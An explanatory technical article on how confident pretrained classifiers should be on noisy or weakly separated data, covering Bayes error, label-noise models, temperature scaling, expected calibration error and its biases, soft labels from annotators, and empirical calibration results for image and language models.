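# Overconfidence of large pretrained models on noisy and weakly separated data

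## What should a model's confidence be when the data are noisy?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of several classes. Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the highest of these probabilities is the model's *confidence*. A model is *overconfident* when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and *underconfident* when it is lower.

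Both faults occur in *pretrained models*, which developers train on a large general dataset before applying or adapting them to a particular task. A hospital might take an image model trained on web photographs and adapt it to a few thousand scans, some of them mislabelled and some too blurred to read. The model should be less confident on data like these, and at least in simple cases we can calculate exactly how much less.

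### From scores to probabilities

A neural network first computes one raw score per class, z₁ to z_K. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking but raises the top class's confidence from 67% to 87%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that language models use the same function. In a language model, the classes are the possible next pieces of text.

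This arithmetic doesn't tie the 67% to how often anything happens, so training has to. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that log loss is lowest, on average, only when the model outputs the actual chance of each label given the input. The *Brier score*, which squares the gap between probability and outcome, has the same property. But the result applies to an average over unlimited fresh data, and a real network learns from a finite set that it may be able to fit label by label.

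### Two overlapping bell curves

With two classes, the *true class probability* η(x) is the actual chance that input x belongs to class 1, and 1 − η(x) is the chance that it belongs to class 0. A model's confidence on each input should be the larger of the two. The best possible classifier always picks the more likely class, so it errs on that input with probability min(η, 1 − η). The average of this probability over all inputs is the *Bayes error* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*). No model using the same inputs can have a lower error rate. The ideal average confidence is therefore one minus the Bayes error, which is also the best possible accuracy.

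Take two equally common classes and a single measurement x. In class 1 the measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 centred at +δ/2, and in class 0 the same curve centred at −δ/2. The distance δ is the *class separability*. Bayes' rule compares the heights of the two curves at x. The logarithm of their ratio is [(x + δ/2)² − (x − δ/2)²]/2, which simplifies to δx, and so

η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δx))

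Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, derives the same S-shaped curve for bell curves of any shared width. The curve rises steeply from 0 to 1 around the midpoint when δ is large. When δ is small, it is nearly flat and stays close to 50% for most inputs.

The best rule answers "class 1" whenever x is above zero. It is right with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, give the equivalent formula for inputs with many dimensions. Some values:

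| Distance δ | Best accuracy and ideal average confidence | Distance from the midpoint at which 95% is justified | Share of inputs at least that far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 1.0 standard deviations | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 69% | 2.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5.9 | about 1 in 100 million |

A model should output 95% or more most of the time at δ = 3 but practically never at δ = 0.5, where a model that does so is overconfident. Theisen and colleagues also proved that no reversible transformation of the inputs changes the Bayes error. A pretrained model's internal features are at best such a transformation, so they may make the boundary between the classes much easier to find, but they cannot reduce the overlap between the classes. Pretraining can give a better estimate of η from fewer labelled examples, but on weakly separated data a better estimate is usually closer to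 50%.

### Calibration is a weaker demand

In most real tasks nobody can observe η(x), because each input comes with one label and not with a long run of them. People therefore check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the answers that a model gives at 80%, about 80% should be right. Guo and colleagues write this as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the label and P̂ the confidence. (Measuring it is harder than it sounds, above all when the test labels are unreliable.)

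A model can be calibrated and still be of little use. Ushio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that outputs the base rate, the overall share of class 1, for every input. If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

A calibrated model can still give the wrong confidence on individual inputs. For the bell curves at δ = 3, consider a model that always picks the more likely class and reports 93% confidence. It is as accurate as any model can be, and it is calibrated because 93% of its answers are right. Yet the correct confidence is 50% at the midpoint and 99.8% two standard deviations from it. Calibration only compares confidence with average accuracy across predictions that share the same confidence, and here that group includes every prediction.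 Log loss is higher for this model than for one that reports the true probability η, because only η minimises it.

A model's accuracy does not determine whether it is overconfident. A model that is right 60% of the time at δ = 0.5, and about 60% confident, may be predicting as well as the data allow, while one that is right 93% of the time but always outputs 99.9% is badly overconfident.

### Doubt that data can remove and doubt that it cannot

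A model's confidence may be below 100% because the outcome is random or because the model has learned too little. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the second uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, as in the coin flip, remains however much one learns from the given inputs. More data or knowledge would remove *epistemic* uncertainty, as in the translation. In the bell-curve example, the overlap creates aleatoric uncertainty. A learner with ten labelled points also has epistemic uncertainty, since it can only roughly estimate where the curves lie.

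Aleatoric uncertainty depends on which inputs the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, offers the rule of thumb that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty but sometimes increase epistemic uncertainty.

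More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a task in which all the training inputs come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the labels in a second region all equal one hidden bit. The uncertainty about the second region is epistemic, but no amount of data from the first region reduces it, while a single label from the second removes it. Young proposes asking which source of data would reduce an uncertainty, and treating more of the same data as only one option.

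Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. In their example, a learner has ruled out all but two models, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many remain. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The distinction therefore seems useful for deciding whether to collect more cases or measure something new, but separate numerical estimates of the two kinds seem much less reliable.

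Ignorance and randomness should both lower a model's confidence, and which of them causes the doubt matters less than one might expect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could equally well be anything. For both coins, the probability of heads on the next toss is one half.

### When the labels are wrong

So far every label has been correct. *Label noise* means that some recorded labels differ from the correct ones. Let a careless clerk flip each label in a two-class dataset with probability ε, whatever the input. A recorded 1 can then arise in two ways. Either the true label was 1 and survived, with probability (1 − ε)η, or it was 0 and the clerk flipped it, with probability ε(1 − η). Adding the two gives the chance that the recorded label is 1:

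η̃(x) = (1 − 2ε)η(x) + ε

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, credit the formula to Natarajan and colleagues. With 20% flips it becomes 0.6η + 0.2, which never leaves the range from 20% to 80%. No confidence above 80% is right for the recorded label, even on an input whose true class is beyond doubt. At δ = 3 the best accuracy against the recorded labels falls from 93% to 76%.

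As long as ε is below one half, these flips don't change which class is more likely, because η̃ is above 50% exactly when η is. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data can therefore still learn the best decisions, but a simpler model may not. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a construction by Long and Servedio in which the data are perfectly separable, but randomly flipping labels at any nonzero rate makes a linear model trained with any of a common family of losses do no better than guessing.

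Errors in real datasets are rarely so even-handed. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, lay out the standard types:

- **Random (symmetric) noise.** A label survives with probability 1 − ε and otherwise lands on any of the other classes with equal chance.
- **Class-dependent noise.** The chance of each error depends on the true class. In the class-pair version, nearly all the errors for a class go to one similar class, so that cats become dogs.
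- **Input-dependent noise.** The chance of an error depends on the individual example, and blurred or atypical cases go wrong more often.

The type of noise matters as well as the rate. With ten classes and 40% noise, errors spread randomly across the classes leave the true class at 60% and each wrong class at about 4%. Class-pair errors all go to a single wrong class, which is then at 40%. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes pair noise as the harder of the two because the wrong labels look plausible. Noise that affects one class more than another can also change which label is more likely. If a clinic records 40% of its ill patients as healthy but records every healthy patient correctly, then η̃ = 0.6η, and a patient with a 75% chance of being ill has a 55% chance of being labelled "healthy".

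Input-dependent noise is probably closest to ordinary human error; *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the canonical case. Islam and colleagues produce this noise deliberately by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers vote on the label. As the contrast drops, a dog loses the detail of its fur and snout and resembles a black cat. A handwritten 4 whose top closes up looks like a 9. Here ε varies with x, so there is no single ceiling on confidence. It is also impossible to tell from inputs and recorded labels alone how much of the doubt comes from bad labelling. An η̃ of 70% is equally consistent with an ambiguous input that is correctly labelled and an unambiguous input that labellers get wrong 30% of the time.

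### Two targets

Predicting the true label and predicting the recorded label are therefore different tasks. Suppose δ = 3 and 20% of labels are flipped at random. Model A outputs η and model B outputs η̃, but both predict the same class on every input. Measured against the true labels, A is calibrated, while B is right 93% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, so it is underconfident by 17 points. Measured against the recorded labels, B is calibrated and A looks overconfident by the same 17 points.

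Minimising log loss on noisy labels pushes a model's confidence towards the probability of the recorded label, rather than the probability of the true one. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) proved this in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* for a linear classifier with unlimited data and only two possible inputs. The classifier's confidence on each input settles at one minus the noise rate of the training labels for that input, while its accuracy depends only on the noise in the test labels. The probability of the recorded label is what an auditor needs to predict what a database contains, but a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is ill needs the probability of the true label.

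Even careful labelling does not always settle how confident a model should be. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and its labels originated in web searches for the full-size pictures. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, researchers showed people the shrunken test images and collected about 50 labels for each. Ushio and colleagues used those votes as the class probabilities η and estimated the Bayes error from them. Their estimate was higher than the error a strong image model achieves on the original labels. No model can do better than the Bayes error, so the votes and the original labels must reflect different class probabilities for the same images.

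### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for a trained model with poor calibration is *temperature scaling*. It divides every raw score by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

confidence = max over k of softmax(z / T)_k

Developers choose the temperature, T, by minimising log loss on held-out labelled data. Raising T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a very large T drives all of them towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability towards the top-ranked class. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes a model's answers. They trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

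Temperature scaling can correct a misjudged δ. If a model outputs 1/(1 + exp(−3x)) on data where δ is 0.5, its scores are six times too large, and T = 6 restores η exactly. Temperature scaling cannot fully correct for random label flips, because η̃ levels off at 80% while a softmax output at any fixed temperature still climbs towards 100% as x grows. A single T can match average confidence to accuracy on the recorded labels, but some individual probabilities will then be too high and others too low. If the held-out labels contain the same flips, fitting T also adjusts the model's confidence towards the probability of the recorded label, even if users care about a different label.

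## How can calibration be measured when the labels are unreliable?

A single prediction cannot show whether a model's confidence was right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a model that is 70% confident in class 1. The label is either 1 or 0, so the confidence differs from it by 0.3 or 0.7, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Calibration measures therefore pool many predictions and compare them with their labels, and errors in the labels can easily be mistaken for errors in the model.

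### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the absolute gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total, so fuller bins count for more. Take 1,000 invented predictions from a two-class model:

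| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 65% | −10 points | 2.0 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 69% | −4 | 0.4 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 80% | +5 | 1.0 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 97% | 90% | +7 | 2.8 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 6.2 points. With more than two classes, this version of ECE covers only the model's top-ranked answer. Lane notes that stricter definitions also cover the other classes, which matters when the second most likely diagnosis is the dangerous one.

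The ECE depends on how we bin the predictions. If we put all 1,000 into one bin, the errors at the two ends mostly cancel and the ECE drops to 1.4 points. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but never add any. With limited data, narrow bins can raise the ECE. Of ten answers at 80% confidence, eight should be right, but by chance seven or nine often will be, and ECE counts each deviation as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers at around 80% confidence and we split them into 15 equal bins, its ECE will average between 5 and 6 points. With 50,000 answers, it will average about half a point. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

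Equal-width bins also tend to fill unevenly, because modern models give most of their answers at high confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites research showing that bins with equal numbers of predictions have lower bias. An ECE of a few points on a small test set is weak evidence about a model's calibration, whichever bins the evaluator chooses.

### Too sure or not sure enough?

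ECE uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In an extreme example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

The simplest remedy is the *signed calibration gap*, which is average confidence minus accuracy. It needs no bins, and it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. The model in the table has an average confidence of 80.8% and an accuracy of 79.4%, so its signed gap is +1.4 points. The gap is this small because the model is overconfident on its high-confidence answers and underconfident on its low-confidence ones, and the two errors partly cancel. Adding up each kind of error separately is more informative. Overconfidence contributes 3.8 points and underconfidence 2.4. Their sum is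 the ECE, and their difference is the signed gap.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that this split is exact for two classes, and they estimate both parts without bins. They use four fifths of the test data to fit a function that converts the model's stated probabilities into observed frequencies. They then apply the function to the remaining fifth and select the predictions whose confidence it would lower. For each of these, they subtract 1 from the confidence if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They add up the results and divide by the number of all predictions in that fifth to estimate the overconfidence. They estimate the underconfidence in the same way, with the sign reversed, from the predictions whose confidence the function would raise. They repeat the procedure with each fifth held out in turn.

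Because the function is fitted and tested on different labels, chance patterns don't inflate the result, and on average the estimate is no higher than the true error. Berta and colleagues checked this on real classifiers' predictions, paired with new labels drawn from known probabilities. Most estimators that fit and score on the same labels overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials. For two classes, the new method typically recovered 84% of the true error.

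### What log loss and the Brier score add

The previous section compared two calibrated models at δ = 3, one reporting 93% on every input and the other reporting the true class probability η. ECE does not distinguish them, but the Brier score is about 0.062 for the constant model and 0.049 for the other.

Berta and colleagues cite the general result that the expected log loss or Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the model's prediction. A constant model that always predicts the overall class frequencies has no calibration error, but it leaves more uncertainty than a model whose predictions help distinguish the classes.

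The drawback is that the total also depends on the data. A model that always claims 99.9% at δ = 3 is badly overconfident, yet its Brier score is about 0.067. At δ = 0.5, a perfect model scores about 0.235 because the classes overlap so much. Log loss and the Brier score are therefore good for comparing models on the same test set, but a high value does not by itself show that a model is overconfident.

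### Wrong labels in the test set

All of these measures assume correct labels. Suppose a ten-class model is 95% accurate and 95% confident, so its average confidence is right, but 10% of the test labels have been flipped, each to a random one of the other nine classes. The model agrees with a label if it is right and the label was not flipped (0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%), or if it is wrong and the label was flipped to the same wrong class (0.05 × 0.1/9, or about 0.06%). Its measured accuracy is therefore 85.6%, which makes it look overconfident by about 9 points.

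Marking errors have the same effect in tests of language models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that its automatic marking had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and that one answer key was wrong. Correcting such cases raised the measured accuracy of a DeepSeek model by four points and of Anthropic's Sonnet by three, and both models then looked much better calibrated.

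If we know the noise rate, we can undo the damage. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, starts from the observation that label noise changes the accuracy in each bin but not the confidence. With K classes and a share ε of randomly flipped labels, the measured accuracy Ã in a bin is approximately

Ã = (1 − ε)A + (1 − A) · ε/(K − 1)

where A is the accuracy against the true labels. Solving for A gives

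A = (Ã − ε/(K − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(K − 1))

In the example this is (0.8556 − 0.0111)/(0.9 − 0.0111), which is 0.95 again. Putting the corrected accuracies into the ECE formula gives a *noise-corrected ECE*. The correction needs only the average noise in each bin, so nobody has to find out which labels are wrong. For class-dependent noise, Penso counts how often each answer occurs with each recorded label within a bin, and multiplies the resulting table by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities.

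The correction is accurate only if the assumed noise rate is accurate. An evaluator who assumes 5% noise when the true rate is 10% will compute an accuracy of 90% and still see 5 points of overconfidence. The correction also magnifies sampling error when noise is heavy. With two classes and 40% of labels flipped, it divides by 0.2, which makes the error five times larger.

Using one overall noise rate can also hide overconfidence in the answers that people are most likely to trust. If most of the wrong labels belong to blurred images on which the model has low confidence, the high-confidence bins contain less noise than average, and the correction overestimates their accuracy.

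### Finding the noise rate from several annotators

Evaluators rarely know the noise rate. If an annotator calls 40% of patients ill, the true rate could be 40%, or it could be 30% with the annotator overdiagnosing. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that more test items don't generally reveal which is true, and that averaging several annotators' labels or taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily do so either.

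How often annotators agree and disagree can reveal their error rates. In a two-class task, the unknowns are two error rates per annotator, one for each class, and the share of items in class 1. Three annotators can answer in eight combinations, which gives seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Two annotators give only three frequencies for five unknowns. But if the evaluator splits the items into those with high and low model scores, there are six frequencies and six unknowns, and two annotators are enough as long as class 1 is more common in one of the groups.

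Once we have the error rates, we can replace each label with a corrected number. Suppose an annotator says "ill" for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Each "ill" then counts as (1 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 1.29 and each "healthy" as (0 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = −0.14. Neither number can be a probability for a single patient, but the average of the corrected labels in a bin estimates the true share of ill patients in that bin.

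This method assumes that annotators err independently and that their error rates within a class don't vary with the model's score. Ambiguous inputs probably violate both assumptions. If a blurred photograph misleads all three annotators, their agreement makes them look reliable.

Hanada and Futami tested the method on photographs where neither assumption was guaranteed. Three people had labelled each image, and CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, gave the probability that it showed an animal rather than a vehicle. An adjustment fitted to the raw votes cut the ECE against those votes from 2.8 to 0.5 points but increased the ECE against the dataset's original labels. The noise-corrected ECE also increased, even though it used only the votes. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one fairly easy task.

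### Why one label per item is not enough

Even perfectly recorded labels cannot show the true class probability of an individual input. Imagine one dataset in which every input has a 70% chance of belonging to class 1, and another in which 70% of the inputs certainly belong to class 1 and the rest don't. With one label per input, about 70% of the labels are ones in both datasets. A model that always predicts a 70% chance of class 1 is calibrated on both, and we can't tell the datasets apart unless the labels follow a pattern in the inputs.

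A second, independent label for each input distinguishes the two datasets. The two labels always agree in the dataset without randomness, but agree only 58% of the time in the other (0.7² + 0.3²). In artificial tests such as *ProbabilityBench* (2026), the designers know the exact probabilities. For other data, the usual way to get repeated labels is to ask several people about each item. The split of their votes is called a *soft label*.

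A few votes give only a rough estimate of how people would label an item. If 70% of people would choose class 1, the standard error is about 20 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with a hundred. The majority label can also change when new people annotate the same items, and *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) had to separate this effect from the benefits of soft labels. Votes also measure people's answers rather than the true class, so a unanimous vote is wrong if everyone misreads an image in the same way.

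### When people disagree

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration should not be tested against the majority label when annotators genuinely disagree. They use ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with 100 votes each on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman who "crafts a design on a loom", and the second is "the woman is sewing". The votes on this pair split 35, 34 and 31 across the three options.

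An ideal model would report exactly this split for every pair. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is much lower. On one part of ChaosNLI, its ECE is 25 points, compared with 14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary pretrained language model. To reach an ECE of zero, the ideal model would have to report 100% confidence on every pair, including the one about the woman at the loom.

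Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the votes item by item. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. A model that gives the loom example 90%, 5% and 5% is off by 0.55. Temperature scaling improved this measure less than it improved ECE. With the temperature chosen on the test data itself, the best case for scaling, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 14 to 3 points, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling removed some of the worst errors, but it also reduced the number of items on which the model matched the votes almost exactly.

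I think the argument is a stronger objection to the majority label than to ECE. If we use one randomly drawn vote per item as the test label, the ideal model is calibrated, because a random vote on the loom example agrees with its top answer 35% of the time. If the goal is to predict what the majority would say, the ideal model is underconfident, and ECE correctly penalizes it.

Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, tested whether model uncertainty could replace annotators' votes as a way to find ambiguous items. They used 29 language models, the largest with around a billion parameters. From these models they computed eleven indicators of difficulty, such as how evenly the probabilities were spread over the classes and how early in training a model learned an item, and correlated them with disagreement among annotators.

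The spread of the models' probabilities correlated only weakly with the spread of the votes. On one part of ChaosNLI, the rank correlation was 0.39 for the smaller models and 0.28 for the larger ones. On another part, it was about zero for the smaller models and 0.13 for the larger ones. Indicators that also used the majority label did somewhat better, reaching 0.44 at most. The models failed more often on items where people disagreed, but different models often gave the same label even though few people had chosen it.

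Mickus and colleagues also trained models on vote splits from a sentiment dataset, which raised the correlation for the spread of probabilities from 0.12 to 0.20 in the larger models. These figures may understate the link, since ChaosNLI contains only items with borderline agreement in an earlier round, the sentiment data had just five votes per item, and the models were not individually tuned. Still, they give little reason to use a model's uncertainty in place of asking people.

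### Estimating the Bayes error from votes

We can also use soft labels to estimate the highest accuracy, and therefore the highest average confidence, that a task allows. With two classes, the Bayes error is the average of min(η, 1 − η), so we can estimate it by averaging the minority share of the votes over all items. Ushio and colleagues analyse when this works.

With few votes per item, the estimate is too low. An item with η = 60% should contribute 40% to the average, but a single vote is always unanimous, so it contributes nothing. Three votes contribute 24% on average, five contribute 30%, and fifty just under 40%. Ushio and colleagues prove that with m votes the bias shrinks as 1/m when η is well away from 50%, but possibly only as 1/√m near it. The method therefore needs the most votes on weakly separated data. For CIFAR-10 photographs, regrouped into animals and everything else,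 they show that about 50 votes per image keep the bias below 0.3 percentage points. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) extends soft-label estimation to measures that give a rare class as much weight as a common one.

Distorted votes can make the estimate too high. If each annotator carelessly flips 20% of their answers, the expected minority share is at least 20% on every item, even when the classes are perfectly distinct. Showing people shrunken images, as in CIFAR-10H, has a similar effect.

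Calibrating the soft labels does not always give a correct estimate of the Bayes error. If two classes are equally common and perfectly distinct, soft labels that give every item the base rate are calibrated, but they imply a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. Ushio and colleagues instead use isotonic calibration, which takes one trusted label per item and finds the best-fitting probabilities that keep the items in the order set by their soft labels. With enough items, this gives the correct Bayes error, provided that the distorted soft labels still rank the items correctly. On real data, they added known amounts of label noise and checked whether the estimates rose as expected. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the datasets.

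An estimate of the Bayes error also provides a test for overconfidence. No model's accuracy can exceed one minus the Bayes error, so a model whose average confidence is above that limit must be overconfident. Too few votes make the estimated limit too high, so an overconfident model may pass the test, while distorted votes make it too low, so a well-calibrated model may fail.

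## Are large pretrained models overconfident in general?

Many pretrained models developed since 2017 are close to calibrated, or even underconfident, on data that resemble their training data, but they shift towards overconfidence when the data change. The common claim that modern neural networks are overconfident was largely true of the image classifiers of 2017.

### The 2017 result

The claim that large models are generally overconfident goes back to Guo and colleagues, who tested neural networks on six image datasets and four text datasets. ECE was typically between 4 and 10 percentage points. This was surprising because research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. They illustrated the change with two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy.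 A 110-layer ResNet, a newer design, was more accurate but much too confident.

| Dataset | Network | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9 points | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Bird species | ResNet, 50 layers, pretrained on ImageNet | 9.2 | 1.9 |
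| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| News articles | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.0 | 4.1 |

Only the bird classifier in this table started from a pretrained model, so the result mostly concerns networks trained from scratch. Temperature scaling removed most of the error in most cases. Fitting a separate factor for each class, a more flexible correction, gave nearly equal factors, which suggests that the scores were too large by roughly the same proportion for every class.

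The house-number classifier looks well calibrated partly because its task is easy, and it errs on only 2% of the images. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, which is the ECE it would have if it always reported 100% confidence. Overconfidence is therefore always small on easy data, but it can be much larger on hard or noisy data.

Guo and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) grew as they made a network deeper or wider. It shrank as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept shrinking even after accuracy peaked. They did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

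### How error can fall while calibration gets worse

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, but calibration also depends on how large the scores are. If a training image has the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, doubling the scores lowers the log loss from 0.41 to 0.14. A network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can therefore keep reducing its training loss by enlarging its scores. If a test image has the same scores but the second class is correct, doubling them raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14.

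Guo and colleagues saw the effect while training a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, log loss on the test images rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. A two-class example shows how both can happen. A model that is right 71% of the time and always 71% confident has a log loss of 0.60, while one that is right 73% of the time but always 95% confident has a log loss of 0.85. Dividing the second model's logits by about 3 lowers its confidence to 73% and its loss to 0.58, below the first model's, so its higher loss came only from the scale of its logits.

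Recent models still show this gap between training data and new data. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) covers seven models that rebuild a scene from images and give a confidence for every pixel. All seven were overconfident wherever true measurements were available to check them. Even a confidence output trained to the optimum of its loss was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on new ones.

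### Model size and model family

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would get worse as models grew. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* on 180 image models from 16 families. Models in a family share a design and a training method but differ in size. Some of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks of 2017. One was the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

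To separate the effects of model size and model family, Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which removes overall overconfidence or underconfidence, and then compared models within each family. Larger models usually had a slightly higher ECE and a clearly lower error rate. But ViT models were better calibrated than equally accurate models from BiT, a family of pretrained ResNets, and changing the size of the BiT models did not close that gap.

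The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a small model's ECE was between 1.8 and 1.9 points in all three cases, and a larger model's varied between 2.4 and 3.1 points with no trend. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

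These differences are small enough to depend on how ECE is measured. Among the BiT models, the more accurate ones had either higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins. The differences may also matter little in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models in a setting where a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One model had an error rate 8 points lower than the other but an ECE 0.9 points higher. This more accurate model had a lower total penalty unless it declined more than about 70% of cases.

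Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was the main cause, because the two best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, the sliding filters of older image networks. Later results make this doubtful. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) found that ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, was better calibrated on ImageNet than an equally accurate ViT.

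### Underconfidence on familiar images

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but had higher expected calibration error (ECE), because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images and had an ECE of 9.4 points, while ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8 points. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt was better calibrated than ViT, with an ECE of 1.6 points compared with 2.1.

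Hekler and colleagues left the cause open. Pretraining on a large dataset cannot be the whole explanation, because the ViT in the older group was also pretrained on one. Newer training methods are a plausible cause. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one training image into another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to the area each image covers. A model often trained on divided labels may learn to assign less than 100% confidence even on ordinary images.

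The underconfidence helped calibration when the images changed. Hekler and colleagues used versions of ImageNet with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. As severity increased, ECE rose for the older models but fell for the newer ones. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, which made overconfident models worse and brought underconfident ones closer to calibration. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, where ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

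This also explains how temperature scaling can worsen calibration. A model might be 86% accurate and 77% confident on clean images, but 60% accurate and 60% confident on corrupted ones. A temperature fitted on the clean images sharpens all the probabilities, so the model becomes overconfident on the corrupted images, where its confidence had matched its accuracy. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 1.8 points at severity level 4 and by 3.4 points at level 5.

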